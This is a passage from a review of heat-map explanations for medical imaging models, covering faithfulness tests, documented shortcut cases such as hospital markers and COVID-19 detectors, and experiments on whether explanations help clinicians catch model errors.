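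Grad-CAM and the plain gradient passed. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop maps by Grad-CAM maps, failed for the same reason. Maps from both methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of the values became scrambled almost at once, but a viewer could still make out the shape of a bird after several layers had been randomized.

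In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the network to memorise the new pairings. If an explanation stays the same when the network is trained on CT scans with randomly reassigned diagnoses, it cannot have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Passing these tests proves little, since even the misleading Grad-CAM map in the lung and heart example would change under random weights. Failing them is a bad sign, but a less decisive one than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images and the task. It used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, so a good map had to pick out that object. Guided Backprop passed this version of the test.

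*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) applied the weight test to eight heat-map methods on chest X-rays. The two tasks were finding pneumonia and finding a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). A method passed if randomising the network's weights changed its map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray. Grad-CAM passed by this standard, and so did Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that had failed in 2018.

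Arun and colleagues also measured localisation, with a score that is 1 for a perfect match to the radiologists' markings. They compared the heat maps with an "average mask", made by averaging the markings from the other X-rays and used unchanged for every patient. For pneumothorax, the mask scored 0.142 and Grad-CAM was not significantly better, so a doctor would have learned as much about the location from the mask. XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, did best of the heat map methods with 0.224, but it failed the weight test. A network trained on outlines of pneumothoraces scored 0.404.

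XRAI located the disease best but failed the test of faithfulness, while Grad-CAM passed that test but located the disease poorly. XRAI's maps still depended on the model to some extent, since they matched the markings better with the trained network than with the untrained one. SmoothGrad and a smoothed form of integrated gradients did worse. On the pneumonia task, their maps matched the markings better with the untrained network than with the trained one.

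### Removing the highlighted parts

A more direct test of faithfulness is to remove the parts of the image that the map ranks highest and measure how fast the model's performance drops. In *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) applied this test to sixteen methods on two MRI tasks, grading brain tumours and detecting torn knee cartilage. They compared each map with a scrambled version of itself, so a score of 0 means the map was no better than random.

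On the brain task, scores ranged from −0.03 to 0.53. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM scored highest, and Grad-CAM scored 0.22. On the knee task, every method tested scored between −0.05 and 0. A method's rank on one task did not significantly predict its rank on the other, which makes it harder for a developer to choose a method from the literature.

In brain MRI, each patient has four types of scan, which show different properties of the tissue and which radiologists read for different things. Grad-CAM produced a single map for all four, so it couldn't show which scan the model had relied on. Jin and colleagues therefore created artificial tumours and confirmed that their model used only one scan type to grade them. They then measured what share of each map's heat fell on the tumour in that scan. Guided Backprop had the highest average, 0.49, while Grad-CAM averaged 0.02.

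They also checked whether a sensible-looking map is a sign of a correct answer, which is how doctors tend to treat it. For the knee, the maps matched medical expectations equally well whether the model was right or wrong. For the brain, some methods showed a difference. With occlusion, which covers parts of the image and reruns the model, the median plausibility score was 0.55 for correct answers and 0.24 for wrong ones, but the ranges overlapped too much for a doctor to rely on the score for a single patient. The neurosurgeons who rated a sample of maps barely agreed with one another about which were good.

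Removal tests have their own weakness, because something has to replace the removed part. A black square is unlike anything in a real scan, and the model may react to the square. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this matters for a model that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The model is a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that divides the image into patches and can leave some out without replacing them. The table gives the model's average confidence as patches are removed in the order the map ranks them, so a lower number indicates a more faithful map.

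| How the test removed patches | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Painted white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Filled with the image's darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Left out of the computation | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

When the test covers image patches with black squares, Grad-CAM seems hardly better than chance. It does clearly better than chance when the model leaves the patches out, which Poolpol and colleagues consider the soundest option. Whether a heat map "passes" or "fails" a removal test can therefore depend on how the test removes patches, so readers need to know the method. HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM throughout, but its guarantee doesn't apply to transformers.

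Tests that don't use black squares may also give puzzling results. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports a chest X-ray test that restored the image bit by bit, in which Grad-CAM scored 0.594, lower than a random mask at 0.683. The paper advises caution about the metric, partly because a related metric disagreed with it and partly because Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused, though the second reason concerns only plausibility.

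### Heat maps against radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough test of localisation. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays from 500 patients to serve as the reference. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings and marked the single most representative point of each. Their results gave a human standard for comparison, which was needed because radiologists' outlines differ from one another.

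The researchers ran seven heat-map methods and compared them with the reference outlines by overlap and hit rate. Overlap is the area that two outlines share, divided by the area that either of them covers. The hit rate is how often the brightest point of the map (or the radiologist's chosen point) falls inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM with a DenseNet generally did best, so it became the main method compared with the radiologists.

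On average, Grad-CAM's overlap was 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76% for overlap and 66% for hit rate. Grad-CAM had higher overlap than the radiologists for two findings with vague borders, consolidation (filled lung tissue) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), but its hit rate was not significantly higher for any finding.

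A model can detect a finding accurately even when its heat map highlights the wrong place. The model detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the map missed the device in almost two-thirds of cases.

Size and shape explain part of the shortfall. In a linear fit, overlap rose by 0.57 from the smallest to the largest examples of a finding. It fell by 0.43 from the least to the most elongated, and by 0.26 from the most compact to the most irregular. The researchers suspect the coarse grid is responsible, since each cell of a 14 by 14 grid is about 140 pixels wide on a typical X-ray of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. The effect of multiple spots is less clear. Maps often merged several spots into one large blob, but the number of spots had no statistically reliable effect on overlap or hits. It did affect how far Grad-CAM's hit rate lagged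 behind the radiologists'. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes multiple targets as a known weakness of Grad-CAM on microscope slides, where one image can contain many patches of tumour. Its successor, Grad-CAM++, was designed to fix this but generally did no better than the original on the chest X-rays.

These results don't show whether the maps were unfaithful. Saporta and colleagues give three possible causes of a poor match. The method may correctly show that the model relies on the wrong part of the image, it may misrepresent a model that relies on the right part, or both the method and the model may be at fault. In the second case, which they call the nightmare scenario, a hospital might reject a sound model because of its map.

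### Different methods, different maps

The fifteen maps of one pneumonia X-ray differed, and so did the maps in a small pilot study of blood smears, *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), which compared Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on the same detections. The average overlap between two methods was 0.58. Grad-CAM overlapped more with the experts' outlines of the parasites (0.79 for one species and 0.73 for the other) than with either of the other maps. In one case the average overlap among the three maps was only 0.29, and the study's scheme would send such a case to a person for review. This is sensible if low overlap predicts errors, but Jin and colleagues' results on right and wrong answers give some reason to doubt that it does.

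*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of six methods, in which the median correlation between their rankings was below 0.5. It argues that such low agreement is often not a cause for concern, because the methods compute different quantities. Researchers should treat a difference as real disagreement only after checking that both methods explain the same output, divide the input in the same way, use the same baseline and have run long enough to be accurate.

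The reply explains why the methods are not malfunctioning, but it does not help a radiologist who sees only one map. The choice of method may also depend more on convenience than on faithfulness. On Jin and colleagues' brain scans, Grad-CAM took 0.7 seconds per patient, while a method based on sampling Shapley values took about 37 minutes. The slower method scored 0.51 on the removal test, compared with 0.22 for Grad-CAM.

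Maps can also change when the method stays the same. Arun and colleagues trained the same network twice from different starting points and compared the maps. For pneumothorax, XRAI maps scored 0.64 and SmoothGrad maps 0.18 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the networks, because two networks can reach the same accuracy using different evidence. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) therefore argues that a stability score for a method alone or a model alone means little.

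The opposite fault is a map that stays the same when it should change. *CASE* (2025) found that many popular methods, including Grad-CAM, often give nearly identical maps for different labels on the same everyday image. Selvaraju and colleagues had shown that Grad-CAM could separate labels, highlighting the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog" in one photograph. If the fault also occurs with X-rays, a map might highlight much the same area at the base of the lung for "pneumonia" as for "pleural effusion", and it would then be no evidence for either.

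### Newer methods and newer models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show little sign that the problem is going away. On the breast scans, Gradient Attention Rollout, a method made for transformers, performed only as well as the ten-year-old Grad-CAM. Lago and colleagues tested two newer related methods, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM, on synthetic mammograms, for which they knew each lesion's exact location. The maps changed noticeably with the X-ray dose and when the image was rotated, although the model's accuracy stayed stable. The 50-degree rotation they illustrate is far more than a patient's posture would cause, but doses do vary in practice.

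Vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, do worse. Their heat maps often show attention, the weight the model gives each patch of the image while it writes its answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, compared these maps with the effect of covering each of 256 squares of a chest X-ray, one at a time. In a faithful map, the highlighted squares would be the ones that change the answer most when covered. For three versions of the medical model MedGemma, the correlation between a square's attention and the effect of covering it was slightly negative, between −0.05 and −0.17. On a second dataset it was about +0.06. The maps therefore contained almost no information about which squares mattered, and other methods, including integrated gradients, did not help. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, reached +0.14, but it gave the same answer without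 the X-ray 99.1% of the time, so its answers hardly depended on the image that the maps were meant to explain.

As a control, Sadanandan and Behzadan ran Grad-CAM on two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, using outlines from Saporta and colleagues' project. These maps matched the outlines significantly better than shuffled maps did, so the test can detect a signal. But the classifiers' advantage in localisation is smaller than the paper implies. For the DenseNet, the brightest point fell inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, and 21% of the heat was inside. The best MedGemma maps reached 51% and 21% on the same measures. The paper reports correlations with the covering test only for the vision-language models, so it doesn't show how well a classifier's map would have done on that test.

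### When a coarse map is good enough

Supporters of heat maps can reply that the maps don't need to trace the edge of a lesion. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, a news article about the Saporta study, describes the more modest purpose of checking whether a model focuses on the same areas as a doctor or on irrelevant ones. A coarse map could do that, and developers have found models relying on markers at the edge of the film.

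This works only if the method is faithful for the network in question, as Grad-CAM is for a DenseNet, cell by cell, and if the places to be told apart are several cells apart. A 7 by 7 grid can separate the lower lung from a metal "L" in the corner of the film, but it can't separate an opacity from the heart border next to it. The radiologist had this problem with the pneumonia map.

Heat on the corner marker is a good reason to investigate the model, but heat on the lung does not show that the model is sound, because something other than the opacity may be responsible. A pattern across hundreds of X-rays is much stronger evidence than one map. Saporta and colleagues likewise accept heat maps as a tool for developing and understanding models but consider them too unreliable to validate a decision about an individual patient.

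A developer who suspects the marker can then cover it and rerun the model. Sadanandan and Behzadan did something similar with CheXagent, a chest X-ray model whose attention they could not extract. They covered the area that radiologists had marked and compared the effect with covering a random area of the same size. The marked area affected the answer much more on one dataset, but on another the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. A model that relies on the right area at one hospital therefore needs checking again at the next.

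## Documented cases of medical models using the wrong evidence

A shortcut is a feature, such as the metal "L" or "R" at the edge of an X-ray, that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Researchers have traced the results of several medical models to shortcuts or other misleading patterns in hospital data. Because they know at least roughly what each model was using, they can ask whether a clinician would have learned the same thing from an explanation.

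### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. The best network learned from X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking.

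Much of the first result probably came from the network telling the two hospitals apart. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, gives an AUC of 0.861. That ranking can't separate patients within one hospital, where the network's AUC was only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH).

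An experiment by Zech and colleagues supported the suspicion, raised by the outside test, that the network was using the hospital as evidence of pneumonia. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network scored 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 on Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the score rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on Indiana.

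Later papers often cite this as the case of a model that relied on the metal marker. The heat maps did highlight the marker, but they came from a second network, which the researchers had trained to identify the hospital. Even for that network, the marker was one clue among many. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The marker stood out only after the researchers subtracted the average from the maps. Someone who saw only the finished map might crop out the marker, but the network would still have identified the hospital from the rest of the X-ray.

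The same thing can happen inside one hospital. Another network separated Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its ward X-rays without a single error. The researchers discovered why only when they looked through the images. The emergency department used a different make of scanner, and the archive stored the department's images with the colours inverted, so air appeared white.

### COVID-19 detectors

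Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a network the same way to see what it had learned. The 408 positive X-rays came from journal figures and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from NIH, so any consistent difference between the two sources was enough to reveal the diagnosis. On X-rays from other hospitals, the network lost half its predictive performance.

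The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows drawn on the image and the image's bottom corners. For one patient, they highlighted only the diaphragm.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested these leads by editing the images. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. At most four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image multiplied the predicted odds by about 700, because shoulders sat higher in the positive images. These figures come from single images, but they are far better evidence of what the network used than the maps alone.

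A network trained on a better dataset, with positive and negative X-rays from the same region of Spain, also did badly elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues point out that some shortcuts work everywhere. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the beam had passed from front to back or from back to front, at outside hospitals too. If either is related to COVID-19 in both the training data and the outside hospital's data, a model that relies on it will pass a test at that hospital.

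### A fracture detector that did not need the fracture

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a network on hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture. It detected fractures with a moderate AUC of 0.78. The same image features identified the scanner (AUC 1.00) and whether a doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority (0.79). Hospital details such as these, with no image, predicted fracture with a higher AUC of 0.89.

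To find out what the detector relied on, the researchers kept the X-rays with fractures in the test set and chose X-rays without fractures that resembled them in more and more ways.

| How the X-rays without fractures were matched | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| On age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also on scanner, department, priority and other hospital details | 0.52 |

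A network that recognised fractures should have kept working in the last row of the table, but this one did no better than chance. Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed the problem.

The discovery did not come from heat maps, and it matters for how doctors read the model's output. A doctor who takes "high risk of fracture" as evidence from the bone, and then factors in the patient's recent fall, may be counting the fall twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining an image model with patient details as if the two were independent. The combination had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that had learned from both together. The loss is small on average but could be larger for some patients.

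The network worked on small images and reduced each to ten numbers before the final step, which may have erased fine cracks. The researchers ran a similar matching test on an earlier hip model from Australia, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. That model first cropped the X-ray to the hip joint and then examined it at much higher resolution. The researchers had fewer hospital details to match on, so the test was easier to pass, but the result is evidence that a network can learn to find fractures.

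### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to decide which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A rule-based model trained on the same kind of data was less accurate, but people could read it, and they found the rule "has asthma, therefore lower risk."

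Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because the intensive care they usually received worked so well. Caruana (2017) noted in a talk that patients with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. Unlike a metal marker, the rule linking asthma to lower risk correctly predicts what happens to patients who get the usual care. It becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care. Caruana (2022) describes the same pneumonia model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before it guides treatment.

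Only a reader who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous could recognise the problem. The project team assumed that the neural network had also learned to rate patients with asthma as low risk, so they did not use it on patients. They knew several ways to correct it for asthma, but they could not tell what else it had learned. For instance, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment, leading the network to rate them as low risk. The team chose logistic regression, in which they could simply change the weight for asthma.

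Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the data from 14,199 patients using a model that adds up a separate graph for each feature, plus a few graphs for pairs of features. The model again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk by Caruana, nobody had noticed the chest pain pattern in the 1990s because the rule-based model happened to have no rule about it. Reading one model is therefore not a reliable way to find out what another has learned from the same data.

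The graphs also revealed problems in the records. The heart rate graph was oddly flat between 40 and 120 because the dataset contained no heart rates in that range. Hospitals had apparently coded them all as zero, meaning normal or not measured. An expert can flatten or redraw a faulty graph without retraining the model. Readability did not reduce accuracy here either, since this model had the highest AUC of the five types compared (0.858), though the comparison did not include a neural network.

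### Shortcuts with no place in the image

A side marker, a surgical staple or a pen mark on the skin occupies a specific area of the image. If the model relies on it and the explanation method is faithful, the heat map will highlight that area, and anyone can see that the highlighted object is not a sign of disease.

However, a shortcut that has a location in the image can still look like valid evidence. Zech and colleagues mention chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. Drains often appear on X-rays labelled as pneumothorax, so a model may learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. The drain lies inside the chest, close to where a radiologist would look for a pneumothorax, so a coarse map centred on it would seem sensible. Such a model puts patients with an untreated pneumothorax most at risk, because they have no drain for it to detect.

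The make of scanner, the patient's age and the overall brightness of the image have no location of their own. A heat map has to put its colour somewhere all the same. Suppose that a model's score is just the average brightness of the X-ray, and that the map shows each region's exact contribution to the score:

| Region | Brightness | Colour on the map (rescaled from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy lung | 0.2 | 0 |
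| Lung with an opacity | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Heart | 0.8 | 1 |

The map correctly shows that brighter regions contributed more to the average. A radiologist would see a healthy lung left blank and an opacity highlighted in colour, and would probably conclude that the model had detected the opacity. But the model has no representation of an opacity, and a longer exposure or a different scanner setting could change its output.

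Age poses a similar problem. A model might infer a patient's age from thinning bone, and in a hip X-ray the thinning bone includes the part that breaks. A heatmap highlighting the hip would therefore be consistent with the model either detecting a fracture or inferring age.

Something similar may have happened in the COVID-19 maps. DeGrave and colleagues suspect that the heat on the diaphragm and the outline of the heart reflected the patient's position and the direction of the X-ray beam. Front-to-back X-rays are common among patients too ill to stand, so a model can use beam direction to help predict illness. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia model trained so that its output would not depend on beam direction. This model did better at outside hospitals than an ordinary model, which suggests that the ordinary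 one had been using beam direction.

Differences between scanners remain a practical problem. A review by Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, cites a study of 5,478 prostate MRI scans from 13 European centres. Models trained on one manufacturer's scans or one protocol had an AUC 0.05 lower on average when tested on another. This loss does not prove that a model took a shortcut, but a heat map of the prostate would probably not show the cause.

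Models that read written records can use a phrase as a shortcut. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes a model that sorted chest X-ray notes into "finding" and "no finding". The model associated "chest examination" with healthy patients, and it classified a sentence as "no finding" even though the sentence said the chest examination had found signs of disease. The effect across the whole dataset was fairly small: adding the phrase to every note lowered the share of real findings that the model caught by 2.2%.

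### Planted shortcuts

In a real case, researchers never know everything a model uses, but they can plant a shortcut themselves and check whether explanations reveal it. Adebayo, who led the 2018 sanity checks, did this with Muelly and other colleagues in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, the task was to estimate the patient's stage of development, and the researchers pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child before puberty. Other models learned from images with a striped pattern or a blurred background.

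They counted a model as faulty if adding the planted signal to other images switched the answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time. In a sound model, this happened less than 10% of the time. They then compared explanations from faulty and sound models in three situations:

- The user knows about the shortcut and examines images that contain it. Heat maps revealed the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur.
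- The user doesn't know about the shortcut and examines ordinary images. None of the methods could reliably show that anything was wrong.
- The model is sound, but the image contains the tag. Heat maps sometimes implied that the model relied on the tag when it did not.

The marker swap in the COVID-19 study was worth doing because heatmaps can give false alarms. A heatmap may highlight a marker because of the method used to produce it, even if the model did not rely on the marker.

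Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge whether models that classify dog breeds were fit for use. The researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. No type of explanation helped the unwarned participants detect the faulty models. Only concept activation helped the warned participants, and only when the shortcut was visible. This method measures how strongly a model's output depends on a concept that the user specifies in advance. Heat maps did not help either group. The participants were not clinicians and the images were not medical. A later experiment, covered in the next section, gave clinicians models biased by patient age.

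*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more hopefully that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task. The two positions may be compatible, because a calculation can pick up differences between explanations that a person would overlook, and a doctor with one heat map can only inspect it by eye.

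### Faults found and faults missed

Developers have used explanations to find shortcuts that models learned. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes a COVID-19 detector whose Grad-CAM map highlighted the letter "R" on the film. The developers thought of several reasons the letter might be associated with the disease. Newer machines may print it more often, or hospitals in a badly hit region may have used such machines. Patients with COVID-19 also often lay face down, which makes it easier to put the letter on the detector than on the patient.

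The network in *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) generates synthetic X-rays that show what it associates with a disease, and these included catheters and other signs of treatment. Three radiologists then found the same features in a large proportion of the real X-rays. A diagnostic model could therefore learn from this data to use signs of treatment to identify disease, but the finding doesn't show whether any particular model does so.

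Heat maps have also looked clinically sensible when the model was probably using the wrong evidence. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM consistently highlighted clinically relevant areas, often the lower lungs. A finer gradient map of the same model also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations, which the paper describes only as possible shortcuts. A wire is far narrower than a Grad-CAM cell, so a clinician who saw only the Grad-CAM map would have had no reason to ask whether the model was using such objects. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* summarises a study by Bassi and Attux in which the heat maps matched the areas that radiologists considered important, yet the experiments suggested bias in the dataset.

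Medical models are nevertheless often promoted for their agreement with experts. *Fast automated detection of COVID-19 from medical images using convolutional neural networks* reports a correlation of 0.976 between the centres of its highlighted areas and the centres that experts had marked. The correlation measures only where the highlighted areas are, not what the model used there. A 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, still credits systems that highlight lesions with "excellent interpretability". In *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*, the cardiologists Sau and Ng (2023) describe heat maps as better suited to detecting that a model has focused on the wrong place than to explaining the model, which is closer to the evidence.

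### How often this happens

Nobody can estimate from these cases how many medical models rely on shortcuts. Researchers published them because they found a shortcut, and they usually looked where the data made one likely, as with the two sources of COVID-19 images. Most of the models were also research models. Zech and colleagues simulated a screening task, DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt other groups' detectors, and the 1990s neural network was never used on patients. None of these papers documents harm to a patient. The Australian hip model also shows that a search for shortcuts can find none.

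The cases probably also misrepresent how common each type of shortcut is. A letter in the corner of an image is easy to notice on a map, but finding the scanner effect in the hip X-rays required 19 patient and hospital details. Badgeley and colleagues noted that the largest public X-ray collections did not include the hospital details. Shortcuts that aren't tied to one part of the image may therefore be more common than the published cases suggest.

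Cases in which a convincing explanation hid a fault are even harder to count, because people have little reason to investigate a model whose explanations seem sound. Estimating their number would require a representative sample of models in clinical use, each tested with matched patients, edited images and outside data, and a record of what each model's explanations showed before testing.

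## Experiments in which clinicians decide with and without an explanation

The researchers who exposed these shortcuts could edit images, match patients and obtain X-rays from other hospitals, but a clinician using the finished software usually has only one patient, one answer and one explanation. Several groups have therefore had clinicians make decisions with and without an explanation, to test whether explanations help them accept the model's answer when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

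### A biased model and a revealing heat map

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of clinicians overruling a model. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States read written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Two cases came without AI, as a baseline. Six came with a model's ratings, three from a reasonably accurate standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

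| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the standard model, the heat maps may have added 1.5 points to accuracy, but the two intervals overlap so much that this could easily be chance. With the biased models, accuracy was 2.3 points higher with heat maps, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heat maps did not mitigate the harm. The result is a little less definite than that, because the interval also includes a recovery of more than half the accuracy lost with the biased models. Even that recovery would have left the clinicians roughly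 four points below their accuracy with no model.

The heat maps were meant to reveal the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or older. The team had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a pneumonia rating. In the university's published example, the heat map highlights the collar bones, chest bones and spine, where low bone density is a sign of age. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

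To get from this map to the bias, a clinician had to:

1. notice that the colour lay on the bones and not on the lungs;
2. treat this as information about the model, and not as a sign that the map was imprecise;
3. ask what bones could reveal about a patient, and think of density and therefore age;
4. realise that the "pneumonia" rating was largely a measure of age, and set it aside.

The first two steps are enough to justify some distrust, and Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, that the team had expected participants to notice. But the second step is harder than it sounds because heat maps often miss the finding even when the model is accurate, so a clinician with some experience of them might have learned to ignore colour in odd places. The map can't help with the third step because it can't show whether density, shape or position mattered. That step also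 requires the clinician to suspect that age might be involved, and 66.7% of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, according to AuntMinnie's radiology news report *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

Unlike the clinicians in the earlier examples, who read too much into an explanation, these clinicians seem to have read too little into one that was probably a fair guide to the model. The loss was mainly in specificity, meaning that they accepted diagnoses the patients did not have. The results don't show which step they missed.

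### How researchers measure reliance

A drop in accuracy suggests over-reliance, which means following the model's advice when it is wrong. To measure reliance case by case, researchers also need to know what the clinician would have decided alone. Nicolson and colleagues recorded this in their ultrasound study. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from images of the head, without the measurements that sonographers normally use. They judged 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart: first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and its prototype comparisons.

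The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days with both the estimate and an explanation. Only the first improvement was statistically significant. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying its estimates.

A common measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

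Suppose a clinician first estimates 24 weeks, sees that the model estimates 30, and settles on 28. The weight of advice is (24 − 28) / (24 − 30) = 0.67, which means the clinician moved two-thirds of the way to the model's answer. The weight is 0 if the clinician ignores the model and 1 if they adopt its answer.

Because this number doesn't show whether the clinician was right to move, Nicolson and colleagues compare the model's error with the clinician's first error. If the fetus is at 29 weeks, the model was closer, so moving towards it was appropriate reliance. If the fetus is at 25 weeks, the clinician was closer, and the same move was over-reliance. Under-reliance is failing to move towards a model that was closer.

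The definition classifies a clinician's change of estimate regardless of whether the new estimate is more accurate, which can lead to odd classifications. For example, if the true age is 26.5 weeks, the clinician's first estimate was off by 2.5 weeks and the model's by 3.5. Moving to 28 weeks counts as over-reliance, even though it reduces the clinician's error to 1.5 weeks.

Explanations did not significantly change the average weight of advice (0.65 without, 0.71 with) or the share of appropriate decisions (65.8% without, 69.2% with). Concern about explanations usually centres on over-reliance, but clinicians in this study who saw explanations under-relied on the model about twice as often as they over-relied on it.

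The effect of explanations also varied widely between clinicians. Errors fell for six of the ten, by between 0.2 and 7.1 days, and rose for the other four, by between 0.4 and 4.6 days. One of the two who improved most reported that seeing which parts of the image the model used had increased their trust and understanding. This clinician's estimates fell within the model's predicted range for 49% of images before the explanations and 98% after. Agreeing almost every time with such an accurate model is a good way to reduce error, but it isn't evidence that the clinician could tell the model's good estimates from its bad ones.

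Another clinician's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error grew by 4.4 days. They had lost interest in the model's predictions after seeing the explanations and stopped revealing them. A third found the comparisons confusing because the highlighted regions were often unrelated to the test image, with the box sometimes on the back of the skull and sometimes on the front.

No characteristic recorded beforehand, including experience, predicted who would benefit. Clinicians who afterwards called the explanations helpful tended to improve more, but ten people are too few to rely on that pattern. The explanations always came last, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

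### Results in favour of explanations

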